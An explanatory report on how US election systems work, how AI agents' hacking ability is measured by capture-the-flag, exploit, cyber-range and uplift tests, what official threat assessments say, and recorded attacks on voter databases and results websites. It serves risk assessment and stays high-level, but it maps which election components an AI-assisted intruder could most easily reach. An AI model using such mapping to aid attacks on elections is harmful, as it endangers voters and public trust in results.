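# Measuring the cyber capability of AI agents against the real attack surface of election systems

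## How elections run on computers and how AI hacking skill is tested

An election system is the set of computers, paper records and procedures a government uses to register voters, check them in at the polls, count their ballots and publish the result. The United States has thousands of these systems. States write most of the rules, and local offices do most of the work of running elections. The Election Assistance Commission (EAC), the federal agency that surveys those offices, lists 6,461 jurisdictions in its *2024 EAVS Data Brief* (2026). They range from about a hundred voters to several million, according to *Evaluación de riesgo cibernético a la infraestructura electoral* (2020), the Spanish edition of a risk assessment by the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

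A system's attack surface is all the points where an outsider or insider could try to affect it. AI agents, which are models that use software tools to plan and carry out many steps with little or no human direction, can now do much of the work of breaking into computers. AI developers and government institutes measure that ability with dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm. These tests mostly use generic targets, such as puzzles, common software and imitation company networks, so applying the scores to elections takes some knowledge of both the tests and the election. Most public evidence about election systems comes from the United States, so the election described here is American.

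### From registration to certification

How a computer exchanges data strongly affects who can attack it. The Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that writes security guidance for election offices, sorts election equipment into three classes in *Election Systems and Their Network Connections*. Network-connected equipment exchanges data with other devices over a network, which need not reach the internet or be on all the time. Indirectly connected equipment never joins a network but exchanges data through removable media such as USB drives. The third class, which includes mailed paper ballots, has no digital part.

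A resident registers on a state website, at a motor vehicle office, or on a paper form that an official types in. The record then goes into the voter registration database, the official list of who may vote and where. The EAC counted 211 million active registered voters in November 2024, and 103.5 million registration transactions between the 2022 and 2024 elections. The data come from web portals, other agencies and local clerks, so an election office can hardly keep its database offline. The *Essential Guide to Election Security* (Center for Internet Security, 2022) treats the database and the public lookup pages as network connected. CISA reported that, as of 2018, 39 states and territories kept the whole list on one central platform. That gives an attacker a single target containing an entire state's list, although CISA also thought that states probably protect their central lists better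 than local offices protect theirs. Paper records are scarce at this step because they exist only for voters who registered on paper forms.

At the polling place a poll worker looks the voter up in a pollbook, which is an extract from the registration database. It may be a printed list or an electronic pollbook, usually a tablet or laptop, which also records that the voter has received a ballot. EAC's *Electronic Poll Books (EPBs) Usage* (2025) puts electronic pollbooks in 41.6 percent of jurisdictions and paper ones in the other 58.4 percent. (These shares count each jurisdiction once, whatever its size, so they are not shares of voters.)

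Electronic pollbooks vary in how they connect. The Center for Internet Security's *Beyond the Ballot Box* lists them among internet-connected systems, but the Wisconsin Elections Commission says in *Are Wisconsin's electronic poll books connected to the Internet?* that its Badger Books exchange data only with one another inside the polling place. *Election Officials Have Been Preparing for AI Cyberattacks* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says that states require backup plans such as paper pollbooks and pre-printed ballots. However, the Center for Election Innovation & Research's *2024 Voter Registration Database Security Report* says that several states with electronic pollbooks do not require local officials to keep paper pollbooks and provisional ballots on hand.

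Election staff use an election management system to lay out the contests on each precinct's ballot and prepare the voting machines before voting begins, and to combine the counts after the polls close. According to the Center for Internet Security, most offices keep this system off other networks, rarely connect it to the internet, and move data in and out on removable media. The system can still be exposed to attack because the files it takes in may come from a networked machine, and a malicious change could spread to every device that staff program from it.

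A voter marks a paper ballot by hand or makes choices on the screen of a ballot-marking device, which prints them on paper. A scanner then reads the paper and stores a cast-vote record, the electronic record of the choices it read from that ballot. EAC's *Election Administration and Voting Survey 2024 Comprehensive Report* (2025) found ballot-marking devices in 90.5 percent of jurisdictions and scanners in 86.4 percent, while 21 percent did some hand counting. An older type of machine records votes directly in electronic memory. It was used with a printout that the voter can check in 8.9 percent of jurisdictions, and without one in 1.2 percent. Over 98 percent of jurisdictions had equipment that marks a paper ballot or produces an auditable paper record. According to the Brennan Center, a quarter of all votes in 2016 were cast on paperless systems, but nearly every vote now has a paper record.

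Most devices that capture votes have no network connection, but many of the central scanners that process mail ballots in batches share a closed local network, according to the Center for Internet Security. A small group of ballots is returned electronically. In 2020, 31 states and the District of Columbia let military and overseas voters return ballots by web portal, email or fax, according to CISA. Officials can transcribe these ballots onto paper, but the voters never see the paper copies.

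Tabulation is the counting of ballots into vote totals. Many precinct scanners print the totals on a paper results tape, which poll workers often post publicly. Staff carry the scanners' memory drives to the central office, typically in containers with tamper-evident seals, and the election management system adds up the totals, as the MIT Election Lab describes. Some scanners also transmit totals electronically, so a few results appear within minutes of the polls closing. The central office checks these transmissions against the physical drives, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *What Happens to My Ballot After I Vote?*.

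The next step is election-night reporting, in which states and counties publish unofficial totals on their websites and through data feeds to news organisations. The public side of this step has to be online. The totals are also incomplete. The MIT Election Lab found that in the 2020 presidential election, 35 percent of the national vote had been reported one hour after the last state's polls closed and 90 percent after a day, but reaching 99 percent took three weeks. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Election Results* describes differences between election-night and final totals as normal and expected.

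The official result comes from the canvass, in which local officials assemble the records and check and add up the totals. They check that the number of ballots issued to each precinct matches the number cast, spoiled, unused or set aside, and that the number of ballots matches the number of voters, and they investigate any mismatch. Officials in most states also conduct audits, according to the EAC. The local board then certifies the local result, and a state board certifies the statewide result, generally without repeating the local work. Only the certified result has legal effect, and state law sets the deadlines for certification. Matching ballots to voters can reveal extra or missing ballots, but someone has to examine the paper ballots to discover that a scanner credited the right number of votes to the wrong candidate.

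In this account, "offline" describes normal practice, which is not always followed. California's *Elections Code section 19205* forbids connecting a voting system to the internet, directly or indirectly. In 2019, researchers reported that staff had left connections open on about 35 systems made by Election Systems & Software, some for months or longer; the company told Fortune (2019) that its tabulators are never connected to the internet. A working-group draft on the site of NIST, the federal standards institute, warns that a temporary connection can also expose a system. CISA's plan for the 2026 midterms warned that attackers can often reach election infrastructure from general office networks (Coker, 2026, *CISA Unveils Election Security Plan Ahead of 2026 Midterms*).

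### Exposure, alteration and loss of service

CISA sorts the effects of a cyberattack into three harms: exposed data, altered data or system behavior, and loss of service. Officials can correct some of these harms much more fully than others before certification.

If an intruder copies a voter registration database, the exposure is permanent, even if access logs reveal the theft. Copying does not change any votes or alter the list, so its main effects on an election are indirect. For example, someone could use the stolen records to support a false story about fraud. Exposing how individuals voted would be more serious because it would break the secrecy of the ballot.

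Officials can often detect and reverse an alteration if a second record exists that the attacker did not change. For the registration database, those records are change logs and backups, but the Center for Election Innovation & Research found that some states do not regularly test whether their backups work. If nobody notices the change before election day, the voter can usually still cast a provisional ballot, which officials set aside until they have confirmed that the person was eligible. Some states also let people register on the spot. CISA expects both measures to limit the damage. However, provisional voting takes roughly 15 percent longer, so many altered records would cause long lines, and a canvass cannot recover the votes of people who leave without casting a ballot.

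Paper ballots provide a second record of the votes. If voters marked the ballots themselves, officials can recount them without relying on the scanner's software. This is the idea behind software independence, which means that an undetected software fault cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. Paper from a ballot-marking device gives weaker protection, because a corrupted device could print the wrong choice and only the voter could notice. In either case, paper reveals errors only if officials check it. CISA describes a paper record as a first step and says that officials must also audit regularly to give voters broad assurance that errors will be found.

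Altered election-night totals are the easiest case to correct, because the tapes, drives and ballots still exist and the canvass uses them, not the website. The lasting damage is to trust in the result. The Center for Internet Security points to the confusion that would follow if the first reported outcome differed from the certified one.

Loss of service is usually obvious immediately, but whether the harm can be undone depends on timing. If a county's tabulation computers fail on election night, it can count the same ballots the next day, as long as it meets the legal deadline. When pollbooks fail at eight in the morning, the county has only until the polls close to recover. Without printed lists, it may turn away voters, and no later procedure can recover their lost votes.

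The scale of these harms depends on what is attacked. Tampering with one voting machine in use affects one polling place, but tampering with the central preparation of machines can affect a whole jurisdiction. *Securing U.S. Elections* (Hodgson, Chan and colleagues, 2022), a risk-ranking method published by the research institute RAND, therefore scores scale separately from an attack's likelihood of success and from how badly it would impede the election.

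| Component | What can reveal or correct altered data before certification | What can replace lost service |
|---|---|---|
| Voter registration database | Change logs, backups, provisional ballots | Backup copy, printed pollbooks |
| Electronic pollbook | Comparison with the database, provisional ballots | Paper pollbook |
| Election management system | Tests of machines before voting, hand check of paper ballots | Restored backup |
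| Ballot-marking device | The voter reading the printout | Pre-printed ballots |
| Scanner | Hand check of paper ballots | Another scanner, hand count |
| Results website | Results tapes, memory drives, the canvass | Posted tapes, direct reports to the media |

### Four kinds of capability test

Early tests of AI cyber skill often used multiple-choice questions, which measure knowledge. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) cautions that these questions alone may not reflect what a competent attacker can do. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), a collection of existing tests, separates knowledge questions from practical exercises in isolated software environments. The four kinds of test below are all practical. A developer may tie the results to a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it has promised extra safeguards.

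*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines a capture-the-flag challenge as one in which the agent must get into a server and find a particular piece of text, the flag. Finding the flag proves success, so a program can do the marking. The score is normally the share of challenges solved, and it depends on how hard the set is and how many attempts the testers allow. A high score means that the agent can find and use the kinds of weaknesses in the set when it knows that a solution exists and roughly where to look. The designer planted those weaknesses, whereas a real system may not have one that the agent can exploit. The challenges also seldom penalise an agent for activity that a defender would notice.

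Benchmarks of finding and exploiting flaws use software that people actually run, or close copies of it. Testers usually choose programs with known flaws and ask the agent to locate a flaw, trigger it, or use it to gain access. Triggering a flaw doesn't always lead to access, because many flaws only cause a crash. The score is the share of known flaws that the agent handled or, if it could search freely, the number of new flaws that the testers could confirm. Either score measures skill only on that software and under the test's conditions, including the important one of whether the agent had access to the source code. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, points out that comparing scores across benchmarks is risky because they differ in the type of task, in what counts as success, and in the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools.

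A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which testers can safely let an attack run and score it. The agent starts with little or no access and must work through many steps, moving from machine to machine, to reach a set goal such as control of a central server. Testers report how many steps it completed or the share of attempts in which it reached the end. Finishing a range shows that an agent can sustain a long intrusion and recover from its own mistakes, which a single puzzle cannot show, but the result is still evidence about one particular network. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay from June 2026, describes a gap between evaluations and reality, where environments are more complex and defenders respond. A range's score therefore means something considerably different depending on whether the range includes such defenders.

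The last kind of test, the human uplift trial, compares how well people attack a test system with and without an AI model. The difference is the uplift. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), an early example, 62 volunteers at Meta, half of them security experts, worked for an hour with a search engine and then for an hour with both the search engine and the model Llama 3 405b. Everyone used the model second, on a different challenge, so its help is hard to separate from the effects of practice, fatigue or an easier task. *Beyond Automation* (2026) has a stronger design. Its researchers matched 40 participants in pairs and randomly assigned one of each pair to work with an AI coding agent and the other to work without any language model. They awarded points for each verified finding, from 1 for information with no demonstrated impact to 8 for complete compromise of a target. Four minor weaknesses at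 2 points each therefore score as much as one complete compromise, so a higher score does not necessarily mean more break-ins. Uplift also depends on the participants' existing skill, and help that makes a novice a passable intruder may add little to the abilities of a state intelligence service.

None of these scores applies to an election until someone connects it to a component of the election system and a harm. An agent that reliably finishes cyber ranges has shown much of the skill needed to reach a registration database or a results website, where network defences are the main obstacle. That skill is less useful against a ballot scanner that has never been connected to a network, and if the agent did corrupt the scanner's totals, officials could still count the ballots by hand. A high score matters for elections only if the skill tested is the one an attacker needs to cause harm that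 cannot be repaired.

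## What official and expert threat assessments say

A threat assessment is a judgement about who might attack a system, which part they would attack and what harm would follow. Published assessments of election systems draw on very different material, including secret intelligence, test break-ins at government offices, interviews with officials, and experts' reasoning about the steps an attack would need. Most predate capable AI agents, so they are more useful as descriptions of the target than of the attacker.

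### The federal plan of September 2026

CISA published its 13-page Election Infrastructure Security Plan on September 24, 2026, 40 days before the midterm elections. According to ABC News' *40 days to midterms, election officials say new US cyber plan comes too late* (2026), the plan's main concerns are software flaws, break-ins at voter registration databases, insiders, and physical incidents such as the 2024 bomb threats against polling places.

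The plan warns about software flaws along the route from general office networks into election systems. Coker reports that local offices are often slow to fix such flaws. Moving along that route is close to what AI agents do in cyber ranges.

Elections also depend on a large temporary workforce of poll workers, contractors and vendors, and offices may not vet them the way they vet permanent staff. CISA separates deliberate sabotage, such as unauthorised changes to ballot definitions or the registration list, from accidents, such as falling for phishing (a message that tricks the reader into giving up a password, for example) or plugging in a drive that carries malicious files. The accidents probably matter more for an assessment of AI agents, because an outsider cannot easily recruit a county employee but can send thousands of convincing emails. An infected drive is also one of the few ways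 to reach equipment that never joins a network.

CISA recommends long-established safeguards against insider threats: bipartisan pairs to handle ballots, observers at the count, and a record of who held the ballots at each point. It also recommends paper ballots, which officials can review to check that the machines worked and to identify errors. The physical threats are largely separate from computer security. In its own notice on October 15, the FBI (2026) warned that threats against election workers endanger both the workers and the running of elections.

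State officials complained mainly about the plan's timing and about missing help, and much less about its list of threats. Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security secretary, had promised the plan by mid-August. Several secretaries of state told the Associated Press that CISA had not offered some of its earlier services before the midterms, including penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Minnesota expected to pay private firms about $250,000 for such tests. Maine's secretary of state, Shenna Bellows, wanted CISA to bring back intelligence briefings on foreign adversaries. The plan could not replace these briefings because it names no specific threat from Russia, Iran or China in 2026. The Arizona Secretary of State's office welcomed the promised return of CISA's services in its August report, *Day Late and a Dollar Short* (2026), but made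 clear that it would not count on getting them back.

These critics are Democrats. Kris Warner, West Virginia's Republican secretary of state, agreed that CISA had cut back but said that some of its help to his state, including free security reviews of public websites, had never stopped.

The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, rejects the criticism and states in the plan that it has "consistently supported" CISA's services to election officials. In January a CISA spokesperson told Votebeat (2026) that any claim that the agency was not communicating with states was false, but did not immediately answer when asked which services it still provided. CISA has lost about a third of its workforce, according to *State voting officials join CISA security call with election 85 days away* (Landers, 2026). It has also reportedly stopped supporting the centre through which election offices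 shared information about threats. The dispute affects how much weight the plan deserves as evidence, because CISA learns about many intrusions from the offices it works with and may now see less of what happens to them than it did a few years ago.

### Registration databases

The assessments agree most closely about registration. In July 2026 the White House released a set of formerly secret intelligence assessments on a page titled *Election Integrity*. According to one quoted in the page's introduction, central stores of election data, such as registration databases, pollbooks and official websites, are the parts most vulnerable to exploitation, and an intruder could use them to disrupt an election. In its 2020 risk assessment, CISA had similarly judged that attacks on state registration systems posed a greater risk than attacks on voting machines in use, because an attacker was unlikely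 to succeed against many machines at once.

Yet federal agencies have also been reassuring about these databases. The FBI and CISA said in *Malicious Cyber Activity Against Election Infrastructure Unlikely to Disrupt or Prevent Voting* (October 2022) that they had no reporting to suggest cyber activity had ever affected the accuracy of registration information, compromised any ballot, or stopped a registered voter from voting. The attempts they had tracked stayed local, and officials blocked them or handled them with little or no disruption. The Justice and Homeland Security departments later reviewed the 2022 elections and found no sign that foreign governments had compromised registration data or ballots, according to Fortune's *Foreign hackers did not change vote totals* (2023).

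The 2026 plan reports successful breaches of registration databases in at least 20 states over the past decade. This doesn't contradict the 2022 statement, which covers only changes to the lists, not copying. Some of the breaches may also have happened after that statement. Someone who read only the 2022 statement could wrongly infer that the databases had kept intruders out.

"No reporting" is also weaker than "no alteration", because it depends on whether anyone looked. The Senate Intelligence Committee, which investigated Russian activity around the 2016 election, said in its interim findings of May 2018 that it had limited information about whether state and local officials had examined their systems for signs of compromise. It thought undiscovered activity was possible.

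*Securing the Vote* (2018), a consensus report from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, recommends that officials routinely check the integrity of registration databases, install systems that detect tampering, and have backup plans for electronic pollbooks. Its committee included computer scientists, election officials and legal scholars. States have since done part of this work. All of them regularly back up their databases, and all but one keep a copy offline, according to the Center for Election Innovation & Research. An attacker who corrupts or locks the main list therefore probably cannot destroy the records permanently. A more realistic worry is how long officials would need to notice the damage and restore the list, especially just before election day.

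The official warnings before the midterms treated AI mostly as a writing tool. On October 16, 2026, the FBI and CISA told election administrators, campaigns and voters that attackers could use AI to write emails and texts that seem to come from election authorities, in order to steal passwords and personal data. EconoTimes' *FBI, CISA Warn of AI Cyber Threats Ahead of US Midterms* (2026) notes that the alert uses the phrase "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. A day earlier, the FBI's *Scammers Exploit 2026 U.S. Midterm Election to Perpetrate Multiple Fraud Schemes* (2026) described messages that send people to fake registration pages. That fraud takes data from individual voters and doesn't affect the state's registration database. Phishing election staff is a more serious threat to the database, since a stolen password may let an intruder in without any software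 flaw.

Seven weeks later, on December 5, the FBI issued a broader warning that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against government and other critical sectors since at least October (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). CISA said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, some of them on state and local governments. The FBI did not name the targeted agencies, so it is unclear whether they included any election offices. But many election offices share networks with the rest of their local government, so these warnings are more relevant to voter registration than the October one.

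### Tabulation

Experts generally accept that a skilled attacker could break into some of the computers that count votes, but they are much more doubtful that anyone could change the result of a large election without being noticed.

The National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the US intelligence agencies, judged in January 2020 that vote tabulation systems would be hard to manipulate widely enough to compromise results, as The Pulse of NH's *Declassified documents touted by Trump say election systems 'would be difficult to manipulate'* reports. In August 2020 it allowed that foreign actors might manipulate vote counting in isolated cases, but set clear limits on that risk, according to Defense One (2026). The FBI and CISA said in 2022 that it would be difficult to manipulate votes at scale undetected. They based this on the decentralised election system and on safeguards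 such as machine tests before voting, custody records, paper ballots and audits, not on the machines themselves being hard to attack.

CISA's test evidence supports that distinction. In a report released by the government in July 2026, the agency says that in "multiple cases" its testers took full control of state or local networks within hours or days. Free Speech For People (2026), a campaign group that favours stronger election security, quotes the report and adds that CISA rejects the common claim that voting systems are safe from remote attack because they are offline. One reason is that offices often separate their networks poorly. According to *CISA warnings expose America's election security gaps*, an opinion piece by Peter Navarro, an adviser to President Trump, the testers attacked state and local networks, while CISA and the Idaho National Laboratory examined election software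 with its vendors.

This is stronger evidence than a general judgement, because people actually broke in. However, "multiple cases" is hard to interpret without the number of networks tested, and offices that receive a test may not be typical. Controlling a county's general network is also not the same as controlling its vote count. *What Do the Election Security Documents Say About Chinese Interference in U.S. Elections?*, from the think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls the concerns "real, but theoretical". Researchers have manipulated voting machines in controlled settings, but CSIS found no evidence that anyone has used these techniques in a live election.

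The Senate Intelligence Committee reached a similar conclusion in its 2019 volume on election infrastructure. It found extensive Russian activity against state and local systems but no evidence that anyone had changed votes or manipulated voting machines. Just Security compared this finding with the 2026 release. The committee based the volume on interviews and classified intelligence, and published it with heavy redactions. Like the National Academies, it recommended paper ballots and audits.

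*Securing the Vote* makes the most direct argument for that advice. Its committee saw no realistic way to fully secure the computers that record and count votes, so it asked how an election could produce a trustworthy result even if an attack succeeded. It recommended that every state use paper ballots that people can read by the 2020 presidential election, and that people inspect the paper in audits and recounts. It also advised against returning marked ballots over the internet.

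An AI agent skilled enough to break into tabulation systems would weaken the argument that they are safe because breaking in takes rare skill. The argument from paper ballots depends only on officials keeping the ballots secure and checking them, however skilled the attacker is with computers.

### Counting the people an attack needs

*The Machinery of Democracy* (2006), from the Brennan Center, offers a way to compare attacks on voting machines without access to secret intelligence. Its task force of computer scientists and voting machine specialists catalogued more than 120 threats to three common types of machine. For each attack, they estimated the number of informed participants required, meaning people whose help is necessary and who know enough to expose or stop the attack. A poll worker who unknowingly carries a corrupted memory card doesn't count. The measure is based on the idea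 that secrecy becomes harder to keep with each additional accomplice, who might talk or back out.

The task force imagined a close race for governor in a fictional state. It broke each attack into steps, estimated the smallest number of informed people each step would need, and added up the numbers. It then repeated this with various safeguards to see how much harder each attack became.

The results depend heavily on whether an attack is retail or wholesale. A retail attack changes votes a few at a time, for instance when people cast extra ballots at individual polling places. If each participant can change k votes, changing V votes takes about V/k people. Changing 50,000 votes at 20 per person would take 2,500 accomplices, who would be very unlikely to all keep quiet. A wholesale attack changes many votes through one action, such as corrupting software that runs on machines across a state.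 The number of people needed hardly depends on V and may be only a handful. This is why the task force rated software attacks as the least difficult way to change the outcome on all three types of machine, even though they take far more technical skill than casting an extra ballot.

Audits of paper records further increase the number of people an attack requires. After corrupting the software, the attackers would also have to alter paper records in many places or recruit the people who check them, and either would have to be done one place at a time. The task force concluded that a paper record adds little security if nobody routinely compares it with the electronic count.

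In 2009, researchers at the University of South Alabama worked out such attacks in more detail for the Election Assistance Commission, drawing threat trees for voting methods from hand-counted paper to internet voting. A threat tree has the attacker's goal at the top and the ways to reach it on branches below. Some branches are alternatives, so the attacker needs only one, and others are steps that must all succeed. Under the Brennan measure, a set of alternatives requires as many people as the branch that needs the fewest, and a set of required steps takes roughly the sum of the people needed for each step. A safeguard helps a great deal if it adds a required step to every branch, but it may achieve almost nothing if it blocks one branch and leaves an easy alternative open.

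An AI agent could replace some of the specialists needed for a wholesale attack, reducing their number from a few to perhaps one. It could not carry paper ballots out of a storeroom, and hacking skill cannot replace the insiders who would have to do that. Judged by the number of people an attack needs, AI therefore makes wholesale attacks on unaudited systems somewhat easier but does little to help an attack that must also defeat a good audit.

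The measure has three weaknesses. It counts all accomplices equally, but twenty officers of a foreign intelligence service are much more likely to keep a secret than twenty county employees. It leaves out how much skill an attack takes, which is what dangerous-capability evaluations are meant to measure. The Brennan task force designed it for attacks that change the outcome of a race, so it is a poor guide to attacks that only delay voting or make people doubt the result.

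### Election-night reporting

These assessments cover results reporting less than registration or tabulation, probably because unofficial totals have no legal effect. But the passage that ranks registration databases among the most vulnerable systems also includes official election websites, and CISA's 2020 assessment named websites among the components of particular concern. The security company Check Point expects attackers to target campaign accounts, fundraising platforms and public websites before voting machines, according to Route Fifty's *Hackers are already laying groundwork to disrupt the 2026 midterms, research says* (2026). Check Point sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in the warning, but its ranking matches the government's.

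Official assurances about the reporting of results mostly concern the final result. According to The Pulse of NH, one of the intelligence reports released in July concludes that cyberattacks could delay voting but "probably would not affect the integrity of certified results". In 2022 the FBI and CISA said that attackers might spread false or exaggerated claims of a compromise, but that these claims would not prevent the accurate reporting of results.

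That may be correct and still leave out the main harm, which is loss of public trust. An attack that posts false totals for an hour or takes a results page offline might need only one informed participant. Loss of trust is the harm attackers could cause most easily, but none of these assessments estimates how many voters would stop trusting a result after such an incident, or for how long.

### Assessments from outside the United States

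Canada's federal elections use paper ballots that officials count by hand. In *Cyber Threats to Canada's Democratic Process* (2017), the Communications Security Establishment, an intelligence agency, judged that these elections were well protected against secret changes to the official count. It considered political parties, politicians and the media more vulnerable than the voting itself.

According to the 2023 edition, the share of national elections worldwide with reported cyber activity against them rose from 10 percent in 2015 to 26 percent in 2022. These figures are closer to a base rate than anything in the American plan, but they count many kinds of reported incidents, including minor ones, and better reporting could explain part of the rise. In its 2025 update, the Canadian Centre thought it very unlikely that AI-enabled activity would fundamentally undermine the integrity of the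 next general election, but expected the threat to later elections to grow.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre made a similar argument in its annual review for 2023, saying that voting on paper makes interference significantly harder. Hand counting removes the scanner's software as a target, but not the other election systems. European Union cybersecurity authorities, working with the agency ENISA, pointed out in a 2018 compendium that countries which vote on paper may still use computers to register voters, combine totals and publish results.

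### Probabilities, secrecy and politics

These assessments are better at ranking concerns than at measuring them. American agencies use words such as "unlikely" and "difficult" without saying what probability they mean. The Canadian agency publishes a scale that matches such words to percentage ranges, but its judgement about AI covers the whole democratic process rather than a particular component. If a new model succeeded twice as often as its predecessor on a cyber range, the assessments could not be used to calculate the change in risk to registration databases, because they give no starting figure and because skill is only one of the things that determine whether an attack happens. A more formal analysis may help, and CISA said in its *Election Infrastructure Subsector Specific Plan 2024 Status Update* (2024) that it would develop a risk assessment for the election sector in 2025.

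Outsiders also cannot check much of the evidence. An agency may know of an intrusion it cannot disclose, or may know of none because nobody examined the machines, and readers of a public summary cannot tell which. The threat trees and *Securing the Vote* are easier to evaluate because they include their reasoning, but readers cannot learn from reasoning alone what an adversary is planning.

Politics can affect which findings become public and how officials present them, as the July 2026 release shows. The White House's *SETTING THE RECORD STRAIGHT* (2026) said that the documents showed election infrastructure to be "dangerously vulnerable to hacking and manipulation" and accused officials of suppressing the intelligence. News organisations reading the same documents stressed that tabulation would be difficult to manipulate at scale. Both claims have support in the documents, because one is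 about access to systems and the other about changing results. But the White House's account is misleading if readers take evidence of weakness as evidence of altered votes. Just Security asked whether the way the administration selected and declassified the documents should strengthen confidence in its conclusion, and noted that many of them were heavily redacted.

State officials have also grown more distrustful. *Voting officials fear DHS may actually be a threat to elections this year* (OPB, 2026) reports that the administration has sued states to obtain private voter registration data and has tried, in some cases successfully, to gain access to voting machines and ballots. *Trump appointees asked a federal cybersecurity agency to secretly hack a voting machine* (Mannix and Clark, 2026) reports that the request went to CISA, where staff feared they were being drawn into political interference.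 Officials who suspect a federal agency of political interference are less likely to tell it about their own weaknesses, which will make its later assessments worse.

The advice to keep paper ballots holds across different governments and methods. A nonprofit's task force, a scientific committee, a bipartisan Senate inquiry and CISA under the present administration all support paper records, even though they worked from different evidence. Assessments agree less on how likely an attack is, and some of the relevant evidence remains secret. The administration did not publish an intelligence assessment of voting machines before the midterms, partly because officials worried that releasing it so late would cause confusion, according to IBTimes UK's *White House Leaves Voting Machine Report Unpublished Before US Midterm Elections*. The assessment reportedly identifies technical weaknesses that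 election administrators would need to understand, but its findings do not suggest that anyone changed votes.

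## Recorded attacks on election systems

Most recorded attacks on election systems stole voter data or targeted public websites. Investigators have found no cyberattack that changed a certified vote total in the United States. The record includes only attacks that someone noticed and made public, so it is more complete for defaced web pages than for quiet thefts.

### Break-ins at registration databases

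In June 2016 intruders entered the registration database of the Illinois State Board of Elections through its public website. Almost three weeks later, on July 12, staff noticed a flood of queries slowing the system and shut the intruders out. The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2019 report said the intruders had reached as many as 200,000 records. Federal prosecutors, who charged Russian military intelligence officers in 2018, said about 500,000 voters were affected. The committee concluded that the intruders could have changed or deleted records but found no evidence that they had. Slower copying would have put less load on the system and might have gone unnoticed for longer.

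Coker reports that CISA's September 2026 plan lists attempts on registration databases in all 50 states, in addition to confirmed breaches in 20 or more states over the past decade. The 50-state figure means little because attempts are constant. Missouri's secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, says in NOTUS's *States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled* that attackers try to get into his office's election and business files every day.

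The figure of 20 states is more useful, but it is a minimum because it includes only confirmed breaches. Because it counts states rather than attacks, it doesn't show how likely any one attempt is to succeed. The published count also doesn't show whether an intruder copied a whole list or saw only a few records.

In August 2021 attackers broke into the servers of Britain's Electoral Commission, which oversees elections and party finance, and reached copies of the electoral registers with the names and addresses of about 40 million people. Staff did not spot suspicious logins until October 2022, a much longer delay than in the Illinois theft, and the commission told the public in August 2023. The British government later blamed hackers affiliated with the Chinese state. The breach did not affect anyone's right to vote, because polling stations use registers kept by local officials.

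### The 220 million voter records

On July 16, 2026, President Trump said in a White House address that China had illicitly acquired 220 million US voter files. In a fact sheet, the White House (2026) said more loosely that China and its proxies "bought, stole, or hacked" the registration data of as many as 220 million Americans, and that some of this data was not public. In a statement three days before the address, the White House (2026) said that China had compromised the voter rolls of at least 18 states, as well as more than 200 million records not linked to any particular state.

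It is unclear what the total number of files China supposedly took includes. According to CSIS, one of the released documents lists 204,822,241 records in China's possession, and another describes Chinese analysis of data from 18 states. Neither document is dated, so the two sets of data may overlap. Axios' *Trump alleges vast conspiracy to commit and cover up election fraud* (2026) reports 213.8 million registered voters in 2020, fewer than the number of files supposedly taken, so the total probably includes duplicates, outdated entries or files from several years.

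Critics reply that much of this information was already public or for sale. Straight Arrow News' *Trump says China accessed 220 million US voter files, declassifies new intelligence* reports that the states named in the documents all provide historical registration data on request. *Everything Trump’s Election Speech Did Not Prove* (Bower, Curlee and colleagues, 2026) points out that several of the documents describe China scraping voter files or buying them from data brokers. Manbir Gulati, whose company Mojave Research examined voting systems for the government, makes the same point in Defense One's *The government was ready to expand its voting-security work*.

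This reply is probably right about much of the data, but perhaps not all of it. According to a 2020 intelligence review quoted by CSIS, Chinese cyber actors had collected election-related information from sources including "U.S. voter databases". Just Security found the documents too heavily redacted to show how much of this information came from protected election systems and how much from public or commercial sources.

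Even if China obtained all of these records by hacking, it would not necessarily have altered any, because a stolen file is a copy, separate from the list that poll workers use. CSIS notes that neither the documents nor the president's speech alleges that China breached live voter rolls or electronic pollbooks. According to Bower and colleagues, an April 2020 intelligence memo said that Chinese officials had used registration data from several states to study public opinion.

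A copy of voter registration data is enough to tailor an influence campaign, but altering the data to stop people voting requires access to the live system. The White House fact sheet quotes a warning that adversaries could do both, and presents both as possible once a foreign power has the data. An intruder who copied records from inside the live system may also have had the access needed to alter them, as in Illinois, so it matters how China obtained the data that was not public.

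Attackers can use voter data for intimidation. In 2020 Iran ran a disinformation campaign in the name of the Proud Boys, an American far-right group. US prosecutors later charged two Iranians over the campaign and said the two had also taken the records of more than 100,000 voters from a state website.

People can also try to add false entries to a voter list without hacking anything. In October 2020 a city clerk in Michigan reported about 6,000 registration applications from a single source, several hundred of which had irregularities such as birth dates that did not match the attached driver's licences. Investigators concluded that low-level employees of a canvassing company had made up applications to look productive. Officials voided the flawed registrations before the election, according to Bower and colleagues.

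### Results systems and public websites

The best-known attack on results reporting took place in Ukraine in May 2014. A few days before the presidential election, a pro-Russian group calling itself CyberBerkut disabled part of the Central Election Commission's network, including the system for displaying results. Staff restored it from backups in time for the vote. On election day the attackers tried to make the commission's website show Dmytro Yarosh, a far-right candidate, as the winner with 37 percent of the vote, when he had won about 1 percent. Accounts differ on whether the false result ever appeared on the site, but Russian state television broadcast it that evening.

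Ukrainians voted on paper and officials counted the ballots by hand, so the attack could not change the votes. But it could have led many people to believe that the official result was fraudulent. The attackers needed to control the website only briefly, because a broadcaster was ready to repeat the false numbers.

In a much smaller incident on June 23, 2025, attackers got into Arizona's online candidate portal and replaced candidates' photographs with an image of Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, the founder of Iran's Islamic Republic. The Arizona Secretary of State reports that staff detected the breach and took the portal offline, and that the attackers did not compromise voter registration or tabulation. Security officials were moderately confident that the attackers were Iranian or linked to Iran.

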